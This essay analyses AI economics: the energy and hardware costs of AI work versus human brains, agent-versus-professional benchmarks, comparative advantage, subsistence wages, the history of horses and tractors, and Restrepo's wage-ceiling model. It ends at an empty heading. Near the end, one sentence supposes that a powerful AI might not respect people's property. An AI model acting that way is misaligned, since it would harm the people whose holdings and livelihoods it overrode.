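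The comparison changes for nearly all of these tasks if the person would be alive and fed anyway, because then only the extra energy used for thinking counts. Concentrating takes about one extra watt, so a person can think for 14 minutes on the energy of one median Gemini prompt. Poleg's claim that using AI for everyday tasks wastes energy is therefore most plausible if we count only this extra energy.

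## How much of the cost of AI work is energy?

Someone choosing between a person and a machine usually compares their costs, and electricity is a small part of a machine's cost. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 20-watt brain for an hour would cost 0.2 cents. A machine that used a hundred times as much power would use 20 cents of electricity an hour, too little to affect most hiring decisions.

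### Electricity and wages

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Cannell's wire calculation, used this arithmetic in an online discussion to answer people who think AI must be far from matching humans because brains are so efficient. He first wrote that even a machine using 10,000 times as much power as a brain would cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage, then $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts. A reader questioned his assumption that a brain uses 12 watts. At 20 watts, the electricity would cost $20 an hour. Byrnes lowered the multiple to 1,000, which brings the cost to $2 an hour.

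The electricity would cost as much as that minimum wage if the machine used about 7,000 times the brain's power. Nvidia's Rubin would use far less at 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate of brain-equivalent compute. Including the rest of the data center, it would need about 1,250 watts in 16-bit arithmetic, or 12.5 cents of electricity an hour. At 10^17 FLOP/s the electricity would cost $12.50 an hour, and more if the chips ran below their peak speed. So electricity alone could cost more than a low-paid worker only near the top of Carlsmith's range.

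In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, supposes that AI can match the most productive professionals on 20 watts, the power the human brain uses. One cent of electricity would then power five hours of work, for which a professional paid $100 an hour would earn $500.

Shulman argues that companies would respond by building as many chips as they could. He thinks Nvidia's H100 does about as much computing as a brain, though it has less memory, and he puts its price at about $30,000. A person paid $100 an hour earns that in 300 hours. A chip that did the same work around the clock would pay for itself in less than two weeks, so chipmakers could charge much more and still find buyers.

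Shulman expects growth to continue until it reaches physical limits, such as how much waste heat the Earth can release into space. Capturing 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 AI workers at 20 watts each. He values their work at more than $50 billion a year per person at today's wages, but multiplying his inputs gives about $44 billion. Wages for the same work would also surely fall if there were 50,000 times as many workers.

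### What an hour of chip time costs

The table estimates the hourly cost of two chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025 and that the TPU v6e gives Google 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Since the two chips are about equally fast, the TPU costs Google roughly $4,100.

The other inputs are assumptions. Chips and servers last four years, and buildings cost $12 million per megawatt and last 15 years. Servers and network equipment cost $13,000 for each H100 and $4,000 for each TPU. Electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and each chip accounts for 2.5 times its rated power, counting its share of the rest of the data center. The H100 rents for $2 an hour.

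| Part of the hourly cost | H100, bought from Nvidia and rented out | TPU v6e, used by Google |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $0.74 | $0.12 |
| Server and network | $0.37 | $0.11 |
| Building and cooling equipment | $0.16 | $0.09 |
| Electricity | $0.18 | $0.10 |
| Operator's margin, interest and idle time | $0.55 | not counted |
| Total | $2.00 | $0.42 |

Electricity makes up about 9 percent of the H100's rental price. Doubling the price of electricity would add only 18 cents an hour, and electricity would have to cost about a dollar per kilowatt-hour to make up half the bill.

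For the TPU, electricity is nearly a quarter of the cost, almost as much as the chip itself. Much of the difference from the H100 comes from profit margins. The H100's price includes Nvidia's margin, which Epoch AI describes as relatively high, while Google pays only its manufacturing partners. Epoch AI warns that this makes Google's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. If competition reduced Nvidia's margin, the total cost would fall and energy would make up a larger share of it.

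Adding the cost of hardware changes Byrnes's result. His machine draws 20,000 watts, enough for about 11 H100s and their share of the data center. The electricity costs $2 an hour, but renting the chips costs about $23, well above the minimum wage he used. At Google's costs, the $23 would fall to about $9.

As the compute needed rises, chips also become too expensive long before electricity does. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate of the brain's compute, so a machine with the right software would rent for $2 an hour. If the brain's compute is 10^17 FLOP/s, the machine would need about 100 H100s and cost $200 an hour, including about $18 for electricity. The price of chips is the main reason many professionals would be cheaper than that machine.

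### Cheaper answers and larger bills

Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The price of a given result has fallen much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This 750-fold drop is far larger than the average rate would produce. If chips contribute a factor of about 1.5 a year to the average decline, the remaining factor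 of nearly nine must come mainly from better models and software.

Spending has still risen, because people keep finding more for the best models to do. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, according to Fortune (2026). By November, the median was $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above its own costs. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures usage at the same prices.

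The agents' $2,400 cost is more than a day's pay for some researchers but not for others. It would pay for two eight-hour days at $150 an hour. But Shulman says some new researchers at OpenAI earn more than $1,000 an hour, and at that rate $2,400 is less than a third of a day's pay. These comparisons don't show whether the agents or the researcher would be cheaper for the same work.

Very little of the $2,400 pays for electricity. If electricity's share were 9 percent, as with the rented H100, it would come to about $210 a day. That would pay for the power used by more than 4,000 brains running around the clock, but it is less than the cost of an hour and a half of the researcher's time at $150 an hour.

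The true share is probably lower, because the price of a token also has to cover the developer's research and profit. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Yang and Armour measured 3 joules per token for a version of Qwen3-235B. At that rate, a million tokens take about 0.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about eight cents. Even if Fable 5.2 used ten times as much energy per token, electricity would be only 2 percent of the price.

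### Comparing agents and people by cost

*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a set of benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis. That is about $35 an hour, which is less than many professionals earn but hard to compare with their wages, because an hour of a model's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. The model might finish in minutes what takes a person a day, or fail at something a person finds easy.

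The evaluation group METR (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how much agents and people can each improve something on the same budget. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to cut the training time by 1 percent, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour.

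METR then had several models look for improvements to a version of the code that trained in about 86 seconds. The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Their early gains cost less than a person's would have, but each further gain cost more, and people became the better value by the time the budget reached about $3,000 or sooner.

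An agent worth hiring for $1,000 may not be worth hiring again for another $1,000. METR suggests this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found the easy ones, more spending achieves little, while people can keep finding others. Newer models have come out since METR's test in July 2026, so the crossover is probably at a higher budget now.

In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the agents' cost came from experiments on H100 chips rather than from wages or tokens. METR thinks a better setup would have used the chips less wastefully. People also need chips to test their ideas, so expensive computing can raise the cost of human research.

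Expensive models can also be poor value on ordinary office work. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the cost per task on one benchmark ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 did best but fully solved only 3 percent of the tasks. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost more than $1,000. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks. Some of those tasks will go to cheaper models and some to people.

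### Where people still do better work

People keep other work because AI can't yet do it well enough at any price. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The United Nations University explains that the index began with 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, which took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each.

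Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 produced work at least as good as the professional's on 41.3 percent of projects. The best score was 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 16 percent eight months later, according to The Decoder. Some of the rise may come from better test conditions. Agents can now operate graphical programs directly and have up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticizes each draft as a demanding client would.

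On the other 58.7 percent of projects, Fable 5.2's work was not good enough, and free electricity would not have changed that. A client who needs one of those projects done well still has to hire a person, even if that person uses more energy than Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average by the standards Epoch AI applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Work that scores 65 percent can still save an employee time, but someone has to find and fix the parts that fall short.

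AI's remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. Mollick still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, though no longer because of simple errors. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people or the physical world, which Mollick's definition leaves out.

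Computing costs matter when a model can improve its answer by working longer. Fable 5.2 generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model on Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, and cheaper computing would make it practical to let models work even longer. Even then, energy would be a small part of the extra cost. People's advantage in ability may not last either, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than 16-fold in 13 months.

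### When energy could become decisive

Chips are scarce at the moment. Energy would matter more if AI companies had plenty of chips but not enough power to run them. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, factories already made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. AI companies could therefore grow quickly by using an existing industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* now reports that demand for AI chips exceeds supply. It estimates that Anthropic's quarterly bill for computing and infrastructure had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

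A shortage of chips makes computing expensive without making energy more important. Using a chip for simple work then means giving up more valuable work, so people may keep the simple work even if they use more energy than the chip would. A shortage of power could instead drive up the price of electricity. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour accounts for 1.75 kilowatt-hours in that time, so an operator with idle chips could pay up to about $1.14 per kilowatt-hour before the electricity cost more than the chip earned. At that price, the electricity for Byrnes's machine would cost about $23 an hour instead of $2, and a chip that did the same work on less power would be worth much more.

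Energy's share of the cost could also rise gradually. Performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year, while 8-bit performance per joule grew by about a third a year from the H100 to Rubin. If both rates continued and electricity prices stayed the same, the cost of electricity relative to chips would double in about six years. If performance per dollar grew by only 36 percent a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, that ratio would barely change.

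Shulman describes the extreme case, in which factories can build almost any number of chips. The supply of energy, or the heat from using it, then limits how much thinking gets done, and efficiency determines whether people or machines do it. But he assumes machines that match the brain on 20 watts, which would make them more efficient than people, whose whole bodies use 100. People would have the advantage in such a world only if chips had stopped improving well short of the brain's efficiency, which is plausible if matching the brain takes around 10^17 FLOP/s but unlikely if it takes 10^15.

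## Does comparative advantage guarantee a living wage?

Machines that were cheaper than people and better at every task would not necessarily take every job. If there were too few machines to do everything, their owners would use them where they earned the most and leave the rest to people. The economics blogger Noah Smith made this argument in 2024 and reissued it on Noahpinion in 2026 with a clarification, because most readers had thought he was saying that people would certainly keep jobs, when he meant only that they could.

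### Smith's argument

Smith accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people, but argues that people could still be well paid. Every use of AI takes some compute, and the world has a limited amount at any moment, so using it for one task has an opportunity cost. In a society that AI has made very rich, that cost is high, and owners won't use compute for tasks that bring in less than its other uses. Human brains don't use compute, so people can do those tasks, and rich customers can pay them well. Smith imagines $300 haircuts and $2,000 doctor's appointments.

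In Smith's example, an AI running on a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive a doctor, but using it for an hour-long appointment would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient.

Smith's example uses one "gigaflop" of compute. If that means 10^9 FLOP/s, an H100 has a million times as much and could earn $2 billion an hour, yet it rents for about $2 an hour. Smith calls this a toy example, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. But his argument does require compute to be, and remain, worth far more than it costs to build, even though that would give chipmakers a strong incentive to build more.

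Smith also requires that the limit apply to AI and not to people. Compute meets this condition, but energy doesn't, because people need it too. If turning energy into more compute were easy, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith gives the example of the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water and households sometimes run short. The 2026 introduction calls this kind of competition for resources the main economic danger of AI and recommends laws to keep data centers from taking too much land and energy.

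Smith thinks people might not need such laws, because chips are so hard to make. The evidence is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But an expensive factory can still produce cheap computing if it makes enough chips. Chips' performance per dollar has kept rising quickly, so Rock's law is weak evidence that computing will stay scarce.

### A worked example

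Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or write 1,000 letters in an hour. A person can make one design or write 50 letters in the same time, and the quality is the same. Writing a letter means giving up a tenth of a design for the AI but only a fiftieth for the person, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters.

If the person writes letters for an hour, the AI has 50 fewer to write. That saves it three minutes, enough to make five more designs. If the person had spent the hour designing, they would have made only one. Dividing the work by comparative advantage therefore produces more, as it does for the two roommates with their dinner.

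But the person's hour is worth only those three minutes of the AI's time, because nobody will pay more for 50 letters than the AI's work would cost. If an hour of the AI's time costs $2, the person can earn at most ten cents an hour. The economist Pascual Restrepo has derived a similar ceiling on wages for a whole economy.

The outcome is very different if nobody can add AI hours, which is the case Smith has in mind. Suppose customers want more designs than the existing AIs can make and will pay $50 for each. An AI hour then brings in $5,000, and the three minutes of AI time the person saves are worth $250.

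The $5,000 price of an AI hour won't last if builders can supply more hours at a cost of $2 each. They make a profit of $4,998 on each hour they sell at that price, so they keep building. Customers soon have all the designs they would pay $50 for, and later all those they would pay $5 for. Eventually an AI hour sells for about $2, including a normal profit. The table shows how the person's pay changes as the price falls.

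| Price of an AI hour | Price of a design | Price of a letter | Most the person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 | $5 | $250 |
| $285 | $2.85 | 28.5 cents | $14.25 |
| $20 | 20 cents | 2 cents | $1 |
| $2 | 2 cents | 0.2 cents | 10 cents |
| 10 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.01 cents | 0.5 cents |

In every row, the person has the same comparative advantage and earns five times as much from letters as from designs. But the person earns at least $14.25 an hour, the Massachusetts minimum wage that Byrnes used, only if an hour of AI work costs at least $285.

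Cheap AI would also make other things cheaper. In every row, an hour of the person's work buys three minutes of the AI's. Whether that is a living wage depends on how much food and housing three minutes of AI work can buy. If AI made food as cheap as letters, ten cents could buy a lot of it. But food and housing also need land and energy, which AI can't increase so easily.

### Worker or product?

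Steven Byrnes explains in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) that two well-established economic principles lead to opposite conclusions about the price of an hour of AI work. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that together can do what an ambitious adult can, including starting companies and learning new skills.

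The first principle is that labor keeps its value when a population grows. Wages may dip for a while, but people find new things to do. If AGI behaves like extra workers, it will also keep finding valuable work, AI hours will stay expensive and people will keep well-paid jobs.

The second principle is that higher demand raises a product's price only temporarily. If demand for socks suddenly quadruples, the price goes up until manufacturers build more factories, and then it comes back down. Over time it often falls below the old price, because manufacturers get better at making socks. If AGI follows the same pattern, an hour of AI work will become cheap and people won't earn enough to eat.

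Byrnes thinks AGI is both a worker and a product, so its price depends on whether AIs find new work faster than factories can make new AIs. If both happen quickly, each speeds up the other, and the economy grows by far more than 100 percent a year. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because nobody can consistently believe that AIs will find new work quickly, that factories will make new AIs quickly, and that economies never grow at such a rate. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he adds that such a market would have no stable price.

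Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under ten cents an hour to run at today's prices. Ten cents would rent a twentieth of an H100 for an hour, or about 5×10^13 FLOP/s, toward the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain. If AGI cost ten cents an hour, the letter writer would earn half a cent.

One reader replied that wages could fall far relative to the price of computing, but people could still live well by today's standards if other goods got cheaper even faster. Byrnes basically agreed, provided that people still owned some of the capital and could enforce their laws.

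Some readers told Smith that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that no amount of it would make comparative advantage irrelevant. Smith expects the opportunity cost of using AI to keep rising "without limit", because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI.

Smith is right that comparative advantage survives, as the table shows, but the opportunity cost of an AI hour doesn't have to keep rising. That cost is the value of the best job that still needs an AI hour. Once there are enough AIs for all the $50 designs, the next hour goes to something less valuable. Demand could grow a thousandfold and an AI hour would still cost $2, as long as builders added enough AIs to meet it.

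Demand for AI chips currently exceeds supply, but an H100 still rents for only about $2 an hour, so the shortage alone doesn't make AI hours expensive enough to support human wages. Supply is also growing quickly. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. Running around the clock, those using the most advanced models would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so the most advanced AI would still be scarce relative to the human workforce, but the efficient models might not be.

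In *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, Charles Dillon models the labor market to explore how much this scarcity matters. He divides mental work into five levels of difficulty and assumes that AI needs 100,000 tokens to replace an hour of the easiest work and 10 billion to replace an hour of the hardest. In one scenario, employment in mental work is 28 percent below normal by 2030. In another, everyone still has work in 2040 and wages have risen. In a third, almost nobody has work by 2034.

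Compute doesn't run out in any of these three scenarios. Dillon concludes that scarce compute would protect human jobs only if many extremely valuable tasks each needed an enormous amount of it. He admits he mostly took the token figures "out of thin air and intuition", so the model is better for showing the conditions under which Smith's argument holds than for predicting employment.

### The 100-watt "minimum wage"

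If AI hours become cheap enough, people's pay could fall below what they need to live. This was one of the main objections to Maxwell Tabarrok's 2025 essay *What About The Horses?*, which argues that AI is unlikely to do to people what engines did to horses. One commenter replied that people have a "biologically-imposed minimum wage" of about 100 watts, and asked what would happen when an AI that was better at everything ran on 10 watts.

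The energy that keeps one person alive would then run ten such AIs. Someone who works 40 hours a week needs energy for all 168 hours, which comes to 420 watt-hours per hour of work, enough to run 42 of the AIs for that hour.

The economist Ben Golub objected that the cost of subsistence is not a minimum wage. Another commenter answered that the effect is the same, because a person who accepted less would starve unless they had other wealth. Golub is right about the term. A minimum wage law forbids employers to pay less, but a subsistence cost doesn't stop people with savings, a pension or a generous family from working for ten cents an hour, so wages could fall below that cost and stay there. The commenter's point still holds for people with nothing else to live on.

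If chips became so cheap that energy was AI's only real cost, the letter writer could not live on the pay. Suppose the AI runs on one H100, which uses 1,750 watts including its share of the data center's power. An hour of letter writing would earn the price of three minutes of the AI's time, which takes about 88 watt-hours. The letter writer's body uses 420 watt-hours for each hour of work, so the pay would cover about a fifth of the energy the body needs, before counting any energy used to grow food or heat a home.

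Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages could fall this far using a standard model of the economy:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *Y* is total output, *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how much output rises with more labor or more capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

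If AI can do any job, adding AIs has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose *a*, the exponent on labor in the production function, is 0.6, and AI makes the labor supply ten times as large. Output rises only about fourfold, because ten times as many workers share the same factories and roads, and the wage falls by 60 percent. If *b*, the exponent on capital, is 0.4 and capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its old level. But land is limited, and including it makes *a* and *b* add up to less than one. If *b* is 0.3, the wage ends up 21 percent lower even after capital grows tenfold.

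Better technology can outweigh this loss, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He doesn't expect this to last forever, because innovation has physical limits. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100, though the model itself doesn't produce probabilities.

### What happened to horses

For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* explains that a horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, so some people expected canals to reduce the need for horses. Instead, cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways did put stagecoaches out of business. The number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still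 had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine was different because, over several decades, it became able to do nearly everything a horse did. Early tractors were too big and clumsy to work among growing crops, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 percent from its peak.

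Horses kept a comparative advantage even as tractors replaced them. Suppose a horse can plow one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but its lead is smaller in plowing, so the horse has a comparative advantage there. If the horse plows an acre, the tractor has time to haul ten more ton-miles. If hauling them earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer does better without the horse. The letter writer is in the same position when three minutes of AI time costs less than food and rent.

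Discussion of the essay raised a weakness in its comparison of people with horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which should have made it easier for a horse's work to pay for its feed. The essay's author replied that feed was at most about half the cost of upkeep. Tractors didn't make stables, veterinary care or the farmer's time cheaper. AI might reduce living costs more broadly than tractors did, which would make it easier for people to live on a low wage. The author conceded that this weakens the analogy.

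### The best case for human wages

Tabarrok's first essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, also appeals to history. Machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet workers have received 50 to 60 percent of total income for at least 200 years. Automation made goods cheaper, and people spent the money they saved on other things, which created new work. Low-skilled workers also became richer while competing with a growing number of people who were better than them at everything.

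This record is good evidence about machines that do some tasks and leave others to people, but horses had an even longer record before 1900. Low-skilled workers also had an advantage because raising and educating a skilled competitor takes about 20 years. People may not have that advantage against AI. One of Tabarrok's commenters estimates that starting another AI worker takes 20 minutes.

In the second essay, Tabarrok argues that engines displaced horses because they were close to perfect substitutes, meaning that an engine was worth about the same number of horses at every task. AI might be worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists, so people can specialize where they are least far behind. More AIs then increase the amount people can produce, but Tabarrok admits that the price of what they produce could fall by more than the amount rises.

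However, wages can collapse even when AI is not a perfect substitute for people. The AI in the worked example is worth 100 designers but only 20 letter writers, and the person still earns ten cents. A commenter made the same point about engines. If an engine has 100 times a horse's power but only ten times its torque, buyers who want either power or torque will choose the engine.

Tabarrok has better arguments about capital and ownership. Unlike horses, people can use new machines, and technology and investment have raised wages even as the number of workers grew. People also own the AIs and will spend the income on things they value, including other people's work. Tabarrok points out that Google made many kinds of research nearly free, and that people spent the gains on restaurants and health care. Such demand could keep wages up for waiters and nurses even if AI did all the research.

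The economist Brian Albrecht thinks the pessimists assume too much. In *You are not a horse*, he agrees that AI would take all the work if it were cheaper than people and a perfect substitute for them, but says the pessimists' conclusion depends entirely on that assumption. Albrecht has a point for now, because Fable 5.2 still fell short of professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the hourly price of AI doesn't limit pay for work that AI can't do. Smith cites a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can keep rising as long as there are a few tasks that machines can't do. When machines take over the last one, wages drop suddenly, though not to zero.

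Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that divides work between ten people and ten AIs. Even when the AIs are better at everything, total output is highest if the people do some of the work, such as crafts and therapy. When he shared the tool, Krier said that comparative advantage alone wouldn't ensure that people flourish. The tool also fixes the number of AIs at ten, the assumption that matters most for wages. In later writing, Krier relies more on people and AI working together, because firms have a reason to keep people as long as the two together do even slightly better than AI alone. He expects this to remain true for 10 to 20 years.

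The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why some work would remain even if machines did everything better. Comparative advantage is one, but he doesn't think it guarantees a living wage, and wages can fall to zero in his models. The others are preferences and morality. People still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them since 1997, and a dying patient may want comfort from someone who can feel what they feel. Many people believe a human should decide a prison sentence or the use of a weapon, even if a machine would decide better.

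These two reasons support wages better than comparative advantage does, because an AI can't offer work done by a person at any price. A customer who wants a letter from a person won't buy the AI's, even at 0.2 cents. But Susskind warns that tastes can change, especially if machines become much better. Moral objections can also weaken if they depend partly on results.

Customers also need money to pay for such work. Byrnes argues that if people's only jobs were serving one another, their wealth would shrink as they bought goods from AI companies, unless they had another source of income. Shares in those companies or government payments could provide it. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but most people to become much better off because they also have income from investments and other sources. If so, most people would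 live well without a living wage, but those who had only their labor to sell would depend on others' generosity or on the state.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ricardo's theorem does guarantee gains from trade. Without trade, the person in the worked example can produce one design in an hour. By spending that hour writing 50 letters and trading them, the person can get up to five designs. Any price between one and five designs for the 50 letters leaves both sides better off than if they hadn't traded.

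AI couldn't make people poorer if they kept the land, energy and tools they use today, because they could ignore it and trade with one another as they do now. But most workers don't own a farm or a power plant. They buy food and rent homes in markets where AI companies can bid too. If a company can earn more by covering a field with solar panels than a farmer can by growing wheat on it, the company can outbid the farmer, and bread becomes more expensive. Smith sees this danger in energy, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

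The theorem also assumes that both sides respect each other's property, which a powerful AI might not do. Even if it did, comparative advantage would guarantee that people had something to sell, but they might not earn enough from it to live on.

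## What sets the value of human work once computers can do all of it?

The letter writer's pay could never exceed the price of the AI time the letters saved. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar limit on wages for a whole economy in which computers can do every job. He concludes that people would still earn wages, on average higher than without AI, but that their share of total income would fall toward zero. The prediction of higher wages depends on assumptions about chips and land that may be false.

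### Work done by people or by compute

Restrepo treats people and computers as two ways of getting the same work done. For each kind of work,

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *X* is the amount of work completed, *L* is the amount people do, *Q* is the compute assigned to the work, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one person. If *α* is 10, then 50 units of compute do the work of five people. If computers can't do the work at all, *α* is infinite.

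Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually falls to a finite number for every kind of work, his definition of AGI, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, *Q* is a combination of compute and energy. He thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it wasn't human. If the human touch is very hard to replace, *α* is very large but still finite.

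He also divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. Output can't keep rising unless the economy gets more of this work or the work's value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and customer support as examples, and perhaps the work of academic economists.

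In the model, computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets their relative price, and here AI is the larger partner.

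### Why wages have a ceiling

For example, suppose an economy of 100 people needs bookkeeping and engineering, and anyone can do either. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of bookkeeping and engineering, so both kinds of work are bottlenecks. Replacing a bookkeeper takes one unit of compute, and replacing an engineer takes four.

Without computers, 50 people do each job. Output is √(50 × 50), or 50, and each person earns half a unit.

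The economy now gains 4,000 units of compute, along with software that can do both jobs. A person saves four units of compute by working as an engineer and one by working as a bookkeeper, so everyone becomes an engineer. The 100 people do the work of 400 units of compute, which gives the economy the equivalent of 4,400 units. Splitting this equally between the jobs produces 2,200 units of bookkeeping and 550 of engineering. Output is √(2,200 × 550), or 1,100, which is a quarter of a unit for each unit of compute.

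Restrepo shows that output takes this form in general once computers do all the bottleneck work:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C* × *H*)

*A* is the output from one more unit of compute, *H* is the number of people, and *C* is a person's compute-equivalent, the compute needed to reproduce their work in whichever job they can do that requires the most compute. If people have different skills, each skill group has its own *C*. In the example, *A* is a quarter and *C* is four, so each person adds one unit of output and earns one unit. Nobody will pay an engineer more, because four units of compute would do the same work for that price.

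Once computers can do all human work, people and computers add to output separately instead of making each other more productive. If computers could do only bookkeeping, more compute would mean more bookkeeping to support each engineer, and engineers' pay would rise. Once computers can do engineering too, extra compute can also provide the engineering that goes with the extra bookkeeping.

Supplementary work adds a term to the equation but doesn't raise the ceiling on pay, because employers would switch to compute if people in these jobs earned more than *A* × *C*. Restrepo explains that employers leave this work to people only because so many already do it that their pay is low.

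The table shows the same economy with different amounts of compute, assuming that the software for both jobs already exists.

| Units of compute | Output | Price of a unit of compute | Wage | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | none for sale | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 0.25 | 1 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 0.25 | 1 | 1% |

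The wage doubles and then stays at 1, however much compute the economy adds. Output keeps growing, so labor's share of it shrinks toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that wages rise on average. Suppose a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. They could produce as much per person as the old economy did. But a competitive market already arranges work to get the most output, so their move can't raise total output. They must therefore have been adding at least as much in the economy with AI, and earning what they added. This argument applies to the sum of all wages, so people with particular skills can still earn less than before.

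### Running short of compute or of software

Wages change gradually if the software exists and compute is scarce, as in the table. In an economy with many kinds of work, computers take over each worker group's least compute-intensive tasks first. The group's wages fall for a while as its members move to harder tasks, then recover. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout.

The transition is much more abrupt if compute is plentiful before the software exists. Suppose the example economy has 40,000 units of compute but no engineering software. All the compute does bookkeeping and all the people are engineers. Output is √(40,000 × 100), or 2,000, and each engineer earns 10. When the engineering software arrives, output jumps to 10,100 and the wage drops to 1.

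That wage is a tenth of what engineers earned the day before, but still twice what they earned without computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object to Restrepo's comparison for this reason in *Discussion*, their published response to him. Today's workers live in a partly automated economy, and it is unclear whether they would gain from full automation. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to avoid paying workers what they add to output.

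### Humanity's share of all compute

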